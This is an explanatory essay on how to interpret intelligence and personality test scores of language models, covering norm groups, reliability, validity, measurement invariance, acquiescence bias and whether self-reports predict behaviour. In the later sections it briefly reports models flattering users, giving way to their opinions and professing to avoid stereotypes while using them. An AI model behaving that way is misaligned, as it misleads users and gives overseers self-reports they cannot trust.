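# Comparing human and machine intelligence when interpreting tests of language models

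## What a test score means for a person and for a language model

Psychologists and teachers use tests to measure things about people that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning ability or extraversion. Researchers, companies and journalists now give the same tests to large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and report the results on scales that psychologists made for people. *Large language models aren't people* (Heaven, 2023) quotes Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, who says that people have given machines intelligence tests since the very beginning of AI. She adds that the issue throughout has been how to interpret the results, because they don't mean the same thing for a machine as for a human.

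In April 2026, for example, TrackingAI, a website that gives intelligence tests to many models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 130 on an online test by Mensa Norway, the Norwegian branch of a society for people with high IQs. A table in Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* lists this score and a second score of 82 for the same model when it received the puzzles as pictures.

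The press tends to interpret a language model's high score as it would a person's. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* placed o3 above about 98% of people. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) placed OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 above 99% of people for the same score.

### What justifies the reading in people

Mensa Norway's *IQ Test* consists of 35 puzzles. In the worked example the test-taker sees a grid of nine boxes, one of them empty, and picks the shape that completes the pattern from six alternatives. The time limit is 25 minutes, each correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer costs nothing. The number of correct answers means little until one knows how other people did. Test-makers therefore give a test to a norm group, a sample of people who stand for the population, and locate every later test-taker in the distribution of that group's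 scores. If the group has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, a raw score *x* lies *z* = (*x* − *m*)/*s* standard deviations from the mean, and

IQ = 100 + 15*z*.

An IQ of 130 is therefore *z* = 2. On a bell curve, 97.7% of people score below that point, which rounds to the 98th percentile. The 136 in the headlines is *z* = 2.4, above 99.2% of people, so ETtoday's figure is the closer of the two. This arithmetic only turns a count of right answers into a rank.

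Inferring an ability from the rank requires a theory. Psychologists call the attribute they want a test to measure a *construct*, here something like reasoning with abstract patterns. They can't observe a construct directly, so they infer it from answers. A measurement model, the statistical part of the theory, represents the construct by a *latent trait*, an unobserved quantity that varies from person to person and makes correct answers more or less likely. A single question or puzzle, called an *item*, is a poor guide to the trait because a weak test-taker can guess correctly and a strong one can make a mistake. Over 35 items, much of this luck cancels out.

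How much of it cancels depends on the test's *reliability*, or how consistent its scores are. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes three forms. Test–retest reliability is agreement between two sittings of the same test, parallel-forms reliability is agreement between two equivalent versions, and internal consistency is agreement among items meant to measure the same construct.

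A test's reliability limits how strongly its scores can correlate with anything else. If an observed score *X* is the sum of a true score *T* and random error *E*, the reliability *r* is the share of the variance in *X*, across test-takers, that comes from *T*. The correlation of *X* with any outside criterion then equals the correlation of *T* with that criterion multiplied by √*r*, so it cannot exceed √*r*. In Lin's example, a personality inventory has a reliability of 0.40, so its correlation with even a perfectly measured criterion cannot exceed √0.40 ≈ 0.63. Established human tests commonly have reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.90. Even at 0.90, a person's IQ score has a standard error of 15√(1 − 0.90) ≈ 4.7 points, so a score of 130 is better read as "somewhere in the 120s or 130s". Similar caution applies to Voronoi's *Ranked* (2026), which orders the "smartest" models by differences of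 a few points.

A perfectly consistent test can still measure the wrong thing, or nothing of interest. *Validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score. Lin lists five kinds of evidence, which for the Mensa puzzles would come to roughly this:

- content: the puzzles sample the range of abstract reasoning and not one trick;
- response processes: people solve them by working out the pattern, and not, say, by spotting which option looks odd;
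- internal structure: the items hang together statistically as the theory predicts;
- relations to other variables: people who do well on the puzzles also do well on other problems that need reasoning;
- consequences: using the scores has the effects that the interpretation implies, and is fair to those who take the test.

Lin also takes a stricter condition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test measures an attribute only if the test-taker has that attribute and differences in it cause differences in the score.

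On either account, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the puzzles themselves. This is easy to forget when a new person takes a test, because psychologists have usually already gathered the evidence on other people, and it carries over because the new test-taker is the same sort of respondent. Even so, Mensa Norway describes the online test as an indication and not a substitute for a professional test. According to Mensa Norway's *IQ testing*, membership is open to people who score in the top 2% on a separate, controlled test.

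That evidence does not apply to a language model, because all of it came from people. It is still true that Opus 4.6 got more puzzles right than about 98% of the norm group, since that is a statement about counts, but it does not follow that the model has the reasoning ability of a person who scores 130.

*What AI scores while we can still keep score*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes to stop arguing about what intelligence is and instead rank a machine by how rare a human must be to match it. An IQ of 130 corresponds to about one person in 40, and 145 to about one in 750. The proposal is sound as long as readers treat the result as a rank on a named task. But the label "IQ-equivalent 145" makes it easy to misread the rank as a description of the machine.

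Some of the published figures are not ranks in the norm group. Mensa Norway's scale runs from 85 to 145, so the 82 for Opus 4.6 with pictures, and a 73 elsewhere in the same table, must come from an extension of the scale. Two models tie at 145, the highest score, so their scores don't show which would do better on harder puzzles. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* describes a site that calculates each model's IQ from its results on other benchmarks. The site puts Opus 4.6 at about 129, close to TrackingAI's figure, though it gives no model an IQ test.

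### How a language model takes a test

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, a program adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. That text may include the test, a problem called contamination. Post-training adjusts the weights again so that the model answers questions and follows instructions. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the answers that human raters prefer. This can give the model a tendency to agree, which looks like a trait on a questionnaire.

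Software called the harness presents the test items and records the answers, and its rules are part of the test. According to Mreža's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), TrackingAI sends the original images to models with vision and describes the puzzles in words to the others. If a model refuses a question, TrackingAI may ask it up to ten times, and scores the latest answer.

The wordings come from *AIs ranked by IQ*, the tester's own account from March 2024. The tester had noticed that ChatGPT-4 sometimes reasoned correctly from a misread picture, and wanted to know how much of its failure was "bad thinking" and how much was "bad vision". So the tester described every puzzle precisely enough for a smart blind person to draw it. With these descriptions, ChatGPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers out of 35, for an estimated IQ of 85. Two years later, the best model on the worded puzzles had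 an IQ of 145.

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a sampling rule then picks one. A setting called temperature governs how strongly the rule favours the likeliest token. If the model assigns option *i* the internal score *a*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the chance of that option is proportional to exp(*a*ᵢ/*T*). If option B scores one unit higher than option C, the model picks B about 2.7 times as often as C at *T* = 1 and about 7.4 times as often at *T* = 0.5. As *T* approaches zero, it almost always picks B over C. An experimenter can therefore get near-perfect test–retest reliability by turning the temperature down, but Lin points out that this setting may also be the least representative of ordinary use. Repeating a test at temperature 0 mostly reproduces the first set of answers, so it adds little information, unlike testing a person on two different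 days.

The meaning of a score also depends on whether the model answers each item in a fresh context or all of them in a shared one. The context is the text the model processes when it answers. A shared context includes the model's earlier answers, and the model continues from them. Lin argues that if something superficial in the prompt decided the first answer, later answers that agree with it show only that the model keeps a text coherent. In fresh contexts, earlier answers can't influence later ones, but only the model's weights connect the 35 answers.

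Which raises the question of who took the test. There are at least three candidates:

- The *weights* are what every run of a model has in common, and "Opus 4.6" usually means them.
- An *instance* is one run with its own context. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, compare the context to working memory and the weights to long-term knowledge, which makes an instance look rather more like a person sitting an exam.
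- A *persona* is the character in whose voice the model answers, whether post-training or a prompt supplied it.

The choice changes what a score is about. Lin reports that the personality scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date, held steady over some four months of repeated testing that spanned two versions of the model, and yet moved when a prompt gave the model a character to play. Such a prompt does not alter the weights, so the steady profile looks like the property of a default persona. Nor is playing a part a quirk of old models: generating text "as a character", van Duijn and colleagues write in 2026, is what language models seem to do often. The same may hold for ability. A model that receives the Mensa puzzles with the instruction to answer as a bored twelve-year-old might well score lower on identical weights. (Which of the three a contradiction belongs to is a further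 problem, and a later section takes it up.)

A thousand runs of one model are not equivalent to a thousand people taking a test. Lin concludes that a language model is neither an individual participant nor a population of independent individuals, and that statistics designed for either case do not automatically apply. The formula for reliability, for example, requires true scores to vary across test-takers, but a single set of weights under fixed conditions has only one true score. A reliability coefficient of the kind used for people therefore requires a population of models.

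Eight models appear twice in TrackingAI's table in Ekonomim, once with the puzzles in words and once with pictures, which can roughly be treated as two forms of the same test. Six did better with words and two with pictures, with gaps of 6 to 72 points. The correlation between the two scores is about zero, but it rises to about 0.73 if GPT-5.4 Pro is left out. Eight models is a very small sample, and the forms are not truly equivalent, since only one requires sight. But poor vision cannot explain all the gaps, because GPT-5.4 Pro scored 73 with words and 145 with pictures. Something went wrong in that run or in how TrackingAI scored it, and the table doesn't show what. A person with a 72-point difference between two versions of a test would be retested before anyone quoted either score.

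### Four claims that a score may support

People use a model's score to support claims of very different strength. For Opus 4.6 and its 130 they are these:

1. *The items claim.* It answered enough of these puzzles correctly to earn 130.
2. *The prediction claim.* It will do well on other tasks that call for reasoning.
3. *The construct claim.* It has, to some degree, the reasoning ability that the test measures in people.
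4. *The process claim.* It reaches its answers in the way that people do.

The claim about the items needs only a good record of the exact wording, the settings, the number of runs, and the rule for refusals. Even this claim can be wrong, because a model that answers a question correctly once may not do so every time. CryptoSlate's score of 136 for o3 was an average over seven runs, which is better evidence than a single run. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that uses questions chosen to be easy and measures how often models get them right every time. The best score was 92.4%.

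Testing the prediction claim requires results from many models on other tasks, to see whether models that do better on the puzzles also do better elsewhere. People who do better on one test usually do better on similar tests, but this pattern has failed badly for models in the past. Heaven reports that the engineer Horace He gave GPT-4 programming problems from a competition website, and that it solved all ten from before 2021, when its training text ended, and none of the ten from after. GPT-4 had probably memorized published answers. Memorization explains recent scores less well, because TrackingAI now also uses a set of puzzles that it has never published, and ETtoday reports scores on that set of 136 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 130 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These scores are evidence of how well the models solve new puzzles of a similar kind, but ETtoday cautions that they are not a full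 guide to factual accuracy, tool use or long projects. The prediction claim does not require the model to have anything in common with a person. A company choosing between two models can rely on a correlation without taking a view on what causes it.

The construct claim does require people and models to have something in common. The kinds of validity evidence listed above must be collected again on models. This includes evidence that the items relate to the latent trait in models as they do in people (measurement invariance, which the next section explains). Lin thinks good statistics are not enough, because they don't establish what the score refers to in the model. His example is the questionnaire item "I worry about the future". Anxiety in humans presupposes experience of time, a persisting self and a body that threats can harm. Nobody has established that current language models have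 any of these, however consistently they agree with the item.

The claim about process needs evidence from inside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues separate three levels: what a model does, what information its internal activity encodes, and whether the model uses that information to produce its answer. They find that nearly everything known about the cognition of language models is at the first level, behaviour. Evidence that models use the information they encode to produce their answers is scarce, partly because researchers need access to the weights to get it.

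Lin arranges his own, similar ladder of claims so that each rung requires the evidence for those below it. Researchers disagree, though, about how the construct claim and the process claim relate. Lin sees a threat to validity when a model produces its answers by a different process from the one the interpretation presupposes. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) argues that the model's method has to generalise but doesn't have to be the one people use. In its example, a model that has learned a general method of addition unlike ours can add, while a model that has memorised a giant table of sums cannot, because it would fail on any sum outside the table.

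Whether a different process matters seems to depend largely on the construct being tested. Addition is defined by getting the right answer, so a system that uses an unfamiliar method can still add. Anxiety is defined partly by how it feels and what causes it, so a different process may mean that there is no anxiety. Reasoning about abstract patterns seems closer to addition. If so, Opus 4.6 could have the ability even if the process claim is false. But the evidence would have to show that its method carries over to new kinds of pattern, and 35 puzzles are weak evidence of that.

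### Two opposite errors

*Anthropomorphism* is attributing human qualities to a system without sufficient evidence. A reader does this by going straight from "130" to "cleverer than nearly everyone I know", which skips from the items claim to the construct claim. Natalie Shapira, a computer scientist whom Heaven interviewed in 2023, thinks the error is built into giving models human tests. In her view, people assume the tests work because they already picture the model as a kind of person, and so they see greater capabilities than exist. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind similarly said that human tests rest on many assumptions that may not hold for a language model. They were speaking of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and models have since passed many of the tests those systems failed. Better scores do not answer the objection, which is about whether human tests work on models. Van Duijn and colleagues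 still describe anthropomorphism as deeply ingrained, including among researchers.

*Anthropocentric bias* is the opposite error to anthropomorphism. It means applying human standards to a system without justification, or dismissing an ability because the system does not achieve it in the human way. Readers can make this error with the 82 as easily as they can anthropomorphize the model with the 130. Someone who saw only the picture version would conclude that Opus 4.6 reasons worse than most people, although it solves most of the same puzzles when they are put into words. Millière and Rathkopf call this mistake *auxiliary oversight*, the assumption that failure on a task always shows a lack of the ability being tested, when another demand of the task may be the cause. They use *mechanistic chauvinism* for refusing to credit an ability because the method is unfamiliar.

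Psychologists distinguish competence from performance, roughly what someone can do from what they do on a given occasion, and apply the distinction to both success and failure. Millière and Rathkopf object that researchers studying language models use it almost only to argue that a model's success doesn't show competence. They suspect these researchers have a decent motive, the wish to resist hype, but hold that bias in one direction shouldn't be countered with bias in the other.

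They also consider the objection that human cognition should be the yardstick, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from text that humans wrote. They answer that researchers can use a human ability to decide where to begin looking without making it a condition that a model has to meet. This answer is persuasive for the prediction claim and for any construct that resembles addition. It is less persuasive for the process claim, which is about likeness to people, so rejecting that claim because the model works differently shows no bias.

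## Checking whether a personality or attitude scale works on models

A personality questionnaire has no right answers. The test-taker rates how well statements such as "I worry about things" fit them, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Attitude scales, which measure things like sexism or moral outlook, work the same way. Most questionnaires that researchers give to language models cover the *Big Five*, the dimensions psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry and feel bad). *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a review of this research by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), reports that modern models consistently score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism.

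Such scores would describe a person as curious, kind and calm, but they describe a model in the same sense only if its answers depend on those traits as a person's answers do.

### Equal loadings and equal intercepts

Psychologists meet the same problem when they take a questionnaire from one country to another. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the answer *X* to item *i* as

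*X*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ*ξ* + *ε*ᵢ.

Here *ξ* is the latent trait. The intercept *α*ᵢ is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and zero is by convention the average of a reference group. The loading *λ*ᵢ is how many points the answer rises for each unit of the trait, and *ε*ᵢ is noise. A questionnaire has *measurement invariance* between two groups if respondents with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers in both groups. In this model, that means equal loadings, equal intercepts and equally distributed noise.

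Weaker forms of invariance permit fewer comparisons. If only the loadings are equal, one unit of the trait is worth the same number of points in both groups. A researcher can then compare differences within one group to differences within the other, or ask whether the trait goes with risk-taking as strongly in models as in people. But the researcher can't yet compare the groups' averages. The difference between the average answers of models and people is

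(*α*ᵢ in models − *α*ᵢ in people) + *λ*ᵢ × (average trait in models − average trait in people),

and the first bracket could be anything. Take the item "I like to go to parties". Suppose that a model answers one point lower than an equally extraverted person would, simply because it can't go to parties. Models will then look more introverted than people on this item, although the gap between two models still means what it would mean between two people. If the intercepts are equal as well, the first bracket is zero and the averages can differ only because the trait does. For this reason Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, requires equal loadings and intercepts, or the equivalent for answers in ordered categories, before anyone compares the mean scores of people and models.

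Sühr and colleagues give an example of unequal loadings. The item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" belongs to the openness scale of the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on openness is 0.60, so openness accounts for 36% (0.60²) of the variance in the answers. In 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading is 0.25, so openness accounts for about 6%. Sühr and colleagues conclude that the item can't measure the personality of a language model.

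This conclusion is a little premature. Both loadings are standardised, so they depend on how much the trait varies in the sample as well as on how the item works. If 100 runs of one model hardly differ in openness, the standardised loading will be low even for an item that works exactly as it does in people. Nearly all the research in this area has the same problem. Checking a questionnaire requires respondents who differ in the trait, and nobody knows how much models, or runs of one model, differ in anything like openness.

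### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read. To catch them, test-makers include *reverse-keyed* items, on which agreement indicates less of the trait. "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism, and "I keep my cool" is a reverse-keyed one. The scorer flips the answers to reverse-keyed items (on a five-point scale, *x* becomes 6 − *x*) before averaging.

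An earlier paper, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), turned this into a measure of "agree bias". The measure is a respondent's average on the forward-keyed items minus their average on the flipped ones. It should be near zero for a consistent respondent and is 4 for one who strongly agrees with everything. The average was close to zero among about a million people who had filled in a 50-item questionnaire online. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had biases of up to 1.5. These models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. However, the paper tested only these three models, all now long out of date, and GPT-4's bias was high but within the human range, larger than that of 89% of people.

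Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. Of these, 46 had open weights and ten were proprietary, including three Claude models and three versions of GPT-5.4. Each model answered a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, for which the researchers had answers from 20,993 people. The models also took 24 measures of attitudes to risk, both questionnaires and gambling tasks, which 1,507 people had taken in an earlier study. Counting each of the Big Five separately, there were 29 instruments. The researchers presented every item in a fresh context and set the temperature to zero.

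Their analysis starts from a model of the answer that includes both a trait and a bias:

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*.

The midpoint of the answer scale is *m*, here 3. The respondent's trait *θ* is expressed on the same scale, *b* is the respondent's bias towards one end of it, and *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Over many items the noise *ε* largely cancels out, and the respondent's average answers before any flipping are

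forward-keyed: *θ* + *b*,
reverse-keyed: 6 − *θ* + *b*.

A respondent with a neuroticism of 4 and no bias averages 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones. A respondent with a neuroticism of 3 and a bias of +1 averages 4 on both. Differences between respondents in the trait therefore move the two averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction.

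This gives a test. Let V(*θ*) and V(*b*) be the variances of trait and bias across respondents, and assume that trait and bias are independent. The covariance of the two averages is V(*b*) − V(*θ*), because the bias enters both with the same sign and the trait with opposite signs. Each average has the variance V(*b*) + V(*θ*). Their correlation is therefore

*ρ* = [V(*b*) − V(*θ*)] / [V(*b*) + V(*θ*)],

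and adding 1 and halving gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

V(*b*) / [V(*b*) + V(*θ*)] = (1 + *ρ*)/2.

For neuroticism, the correlation in people was −0.82, so the bias share was (1 − 0.82)/2 = 0.09. In models, the correlation was +0.68, so the bias share was (1 + 0.68)/2 = 0.84. Models that agreed more with "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool". For the other four traits, bias shares were 0.09–0.16 in people and 0.81–0.90 in models.

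Meyer and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the bias. Five models gave the same number for every item, but without them the correlation for neuroticism was still +0.59. Language models sometimes handle negation badly, and reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", but leaving out the items with negations changed the correlations by no more than 0.08. The researchers don't know what causes the bias, but it doesn't look like just a by-product of training models to please. Such training should make them agree too much, whereas some of these models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement.

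Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, across a range of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were clearly less biased. Their bias was about that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, about double that on openness and extraversion, and in between on neuroticism. The paper also compares the models with the average of the whole human sample, and even the proprietary models look worse in that comparison. It seems unfair, because averaging over thousands of people removes the noise in their answers, as intended, but also cancels out the real biases of people who tend to agree and people who tend to disagree. Ten proprietary models are also too few for firm conclusions, as the paper acknowledges.

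### Why one-sided questionnaires look reliable

Many studies of models report high internal consistency as evidence that a questionnaire works. The usual coefficient, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of items *k* and their average correlation *r*:

alpha = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61 have an alpha of 0.94, which in people would count as excellent.

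But a bias can make items correlate just as a trait can. After flipping, the covariance of two items is V(*θ*) + V(*b*) if they have the same keying and V(*θ*) − V(*b*) if they have opposite keying. If all ten items are forward-keyed, the bias adds V(*b*) to the covariance of each of the 45 pairs. With five items of each kind, 20 pairs have the same keying and 25 have opposite keying, so the average covariance is V(*θ*) − V(*b*)/9. The bias then no longer raises alpha, and alpha is negative if the trait hardly varies.

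This is nearly what happened. Across the 29 instruments, the proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation among items in models' answers. Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but fell as low as −0.52 on balanced ones, where the items barely correlated. In people the correlation was much weaker (−0.41), and their answers to balanced instruments were still internally consistent.

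The gambling tasks were no better than the questionnaires. When the respondent chooses between two lotteries, the equivalent of reverse-keying is to label the risky one A in some problems and B in others. This distinguishes a respondent who likes risk, and so switches letters to follow the risky lottery, from one who prefers the letter B. If the risky lottery is always B, both will appear to like risk.

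A researcher could give a model almost any profile by choosing the items. Meyer and colleagues scored every model twice, once using only the forward-keyed items and once using only the reverse-keyed ones, and the two profiles often differed. The difference was smaller for proprietary models than for open ones, but still substantial for leading models such as GPT-5.4.

### A large share of a small difference

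The 84% is the share of the differences *between* models that is due to bias. It doesn't mean that 84% of a model's answers is bias and only 16% is left for personality. Suppose that 56 people of almost the same weight each step on a different, badly adjusted bathroom scale. Nearly all the variation in the readings comes from the scales, so it would be foolish to rank the people by them, even though each person does have a weight.

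The formula allows for this. The variance of neuroticism is about ten times that of the bias in people (0.91/0.09), but only about a fifth of it in models (0.16/0.84). Even if the bias varied no more among models than among people, a standard deviation in neuroticism about a seventh of the human one would be enough to bring the bias's share to 0.84. Companies train their models towards fairly similar ideals of a helpful assistant, so a small spread would not be surprising.

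The estimates for individual models suggest both that their biases vary widely and that their traits cluster near the midpoint of the scale, rather than at its agreeable, unworried end. This makes it harder to argue that all 56 models share one strongly pleasant character, and it fits poorly with the high and low scores that Ye and colleagues report from other studies. Most of the 56 are fairly small open models, which may explain some of the disagreement.

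The test also can't detect anything that all models do alike. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Salecha and colleagues in which models' answers became more flattering, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as the number of items in the context grew. The effect was stronger in more capable models. Meyer and colleagues argue that flattering answers can't explain their result, because flattery would appear as variance in the trait. That is right only if some models flatter themselves more than others, since equal flattery would shift the average without changing the variance. However, they used a fresh context for every item, which may have kept this effect small.

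Two design choices limit what the result covers. The analysis treats models as independent respondents, which the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, for example, surely aren't. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the reported intervals suggest, though hardly large enough to make +0.68 negative. The models also answered at temperature zero, where a slight preference for "agree" gives the same answer as a strong one. This is probably less of a problem than it seems, because the link between reverse-keying and consistency also appeared when the researchers used the open models' probabilities for the options instead of their answers. The results cover only the default persona, so they don't show what happens when a prompt supplies another.

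In their abstract, Meyer and colleagues call the profiles artifacts of the instrument and "not properties of the models themselves". But each model's biases were stable, especially within one questionnaire. A stable tendency to choose high numbers is a property of the model, though not the one the test is meant to measure. In the discussion, Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions at all. Models may lack stable traits, or they may have traits that statements about parties don't measure. The data do rule out using these scores to rank models by personality.

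### Whether the items form the expected groups

Another check uses *factor analysis*, a family of methods for finding groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. In people, the items of the BFI-2 questionnaire fall into five groups, one for each of the Big Five traits. In their 2023 paper, Sühr and colleagues gave it to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, a hundred times per condition. Because the models' answers otherwise varied too little to analyse, they created variation by either giving the model a persona with lines like "I love to hike" or fixing its first answer. None of the models produced the five groups in any condition. GPT-4 came closest to treating forward- and reverse-keyed items as opposites, but only to a limited degree.

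Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, compared 365 people in Britain with about 400 runs each of three GPT models on two questionnaires, one covering six personality dimensions and the other "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty. One model gave the same answer to some items in every run, so its answers could not be analyzed. In the other two, answers to the dark-trait items were too weakly correlated to look for factors. The personality items did yield factors, but the largest consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, whatever their content. A tendency to agree or disagree regardless of content would produce this pattern, because after reverse-scoring, runs that tend to agree score low on all these items and runs that tend to disagree score high.

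GPT-3.5's average score for sadistic cruelty is hard to interpret as a description of its character. The score was higher than people's, which on its own would suggest a safety problem. But in the model's answers, cruelty rose with honesty and humility (a correlation of 0.40), while in people it falls as they rise (−0.33).

These two studies and Meyer and colleagues' study have nearly opposite weaknesses. Factor analysis of many runs treats one model as a population. If a model is more like an individual, we have no more reason to expect the Big Five to emerge from its runs than from one person filling in the form 400 times. Peereboom and colleagues accept this. Meyer and colleagues compared different models, so they did not need to treat runs as people. In both designs, the direction of the items mattered more than their content, which is better evidence than either result would be alone.

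The main opposing result comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, revised for *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They had 18 models answer two personality tests 1,250 times, varying the combination of instructions and short biography in the prompt. They then checked whether the scores were reliable, whether the two tests agreed on the same trait, whether different traits stayed distinct, and whether scores related to other measures as theory predicts. Some models, mostly larger ones trained to follow instructions, passed all four checks. Jung and colleagues, whose study is discussed below, count eight of the 18 as passing. Ye and colleagues accept the result as showing a valid "synthetic personality".

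The positive result need not conflict with the negative ones. A biography gives the model a person to play, and a varied set of biographies creates differences in the trait that default models may lack. In the formula above, V(*θ*) goes up and the bias share goes down. The questionnaire may then measure a persona's extraversion quite well, but the score of a model without a biography may still mean nothing. Sühr and colleagues also used personas in their 2023 study and didn't recover the five factors, so the result seems to depend a good deal on the models and the biographies. Peereboom and colleagues warn that they would have accepted GPT-4's results if they had looked only at correlations between total scores, even though its items formed no sensible groups. Meyer and colleagues want researchers to recheck published reliability figures, including these, against the proportion of reverse-keyed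 items.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

For many purposes, a questionnaire is good enough if its answers predict what the model does, even if it lacks the right internal structure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether established scales for sexism, racism and moral values predict the behaviour of 17 models. The models did a realistic task for each scale: they wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users moving to American cities, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

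The scales passed some of the usual checks. Rewording the items changed most models' answers about as much as it changed people's. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47), as people do. But when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism items. The scores also did not predict how the models behaved on the tasks. The correlations were weak or negative, and on sexism and racism the models that behaved worst tended to score lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but used many words like "warm" in its letters for women.

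Jung and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. A statement like "Women are too easily offended" triggers the caution that developers have trained into their models, and a request for a reference letter doesn't. If so, the scale mostly measures how well a model detects a delicate question. But with only 17 models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from zero. The weak correlations with behaviour fall below that threshold, as does the 0.47 correlation between sexism and racism, which a shared response bias could also produce. The study also used only one task for each construct, and counting warm words in letters is at best a partial measure of sexism.

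Studies of personality have found a similar gap. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found that models' self-reported traits did not reliably predict their behaviour in experimental tasks. Giving a model a persona moved its self-reports in the intended direction but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour. Serapio-García and colleagues, however, found that personality scores after such prompting did predict performance on a later task. The results may differ because that task looked at text the model generated. A model that can fill in a questionnaire as an extravert can presumably also write like one, but making choices in character is perhaps harder.

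In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, members of the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the Big Five had been a fair choice. They point out that even in people, the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds 0.20, while answers about what someone intends to do in a particular situation correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. They therefore compared the two kinds of question in 11 models. In one task, a card game with a risk of losing, the Big Five question was whether the respondent is cautious in general, and the more specific question was whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. The other tasks measured honesty about confidence, sycophancy (giving way to the opinions of others) and implicit bias.

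When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour in the first three tasks, which is within the human range. For the Big Five, the correlation was about 0.06. For implicit bias it was −0.59, so the more firmly a model said it intended to avoid stereotypes, the more it tended to use them. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this, since people who try to suppress a bias can show the same pattern, but it makes the answers a poor guide to behaviour if taken at face value.

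Consistency between a model's self-reports and its behaviour is easiest to explain without a trait when both come from the same conversation, since the model continues from its own earlier answers. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the task in a separate conversation, the link survived for implicit bias and honesty but collapsed for sycophancy, where the models' behaviour wasn't even consistent from one conversation to the next. Asking a model beforehand therefore doesn't reveal whether it will flatter its users. Giving the models personas made their self-reports steadier but didn't bring their behaviour into line with them.

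The near-zero result for the Big Five should be read with some caution, because the researchers calculated these correlations within each model, across changes of temperature, random seed and system prompt. If a model's agreeableness stayed the same throughout, its behaviour could not correlate with it. The human figure of 0.20 comes from comparing different people, so the equivalent test would compare different models, as Jung and colleagues did for attitudes.

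### How strict the requirement should be

In their 2026 paper, Sühr and colleagues call on researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and to develop tests specific to AI. They compare a language model's personality score to the reading of a heart rate monitor on a robot arm: if the display shows zero, nobody concludes that the robot is dead. As with the Mensa puzzles, the evidence that gives the score its meaning came from people. Human-looking scores are also weak evidence that a scale works on a model, because a model can get them by giving the same answer to every item. On a five-point scale, human averages for the Big Five are mostly near 3. A respondent that answers 4 to every item of a balanced questionnaire, where half the items are reverse-scored, also averages 3, because half of its answers count as 4 and the other half as 2.

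*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) objects that people don't meet this standard either. Tests of factor structure and invariance often fail between human cultures and ethnic groups, so it would be strange to expect a model to resemble people more closely than people resemble one another. The paper dismisses such tests as "trivial and irrelevant" for judging how well models simulate personality. The objection has some merit, because the British sample of Peereboom and colleagues fitted the published six-factor structure only moderately well, with a fit index of 0.75 where researchers usually want at least 0.90. A study that tested only models and found that they fell short of 0.90 would have proved little.

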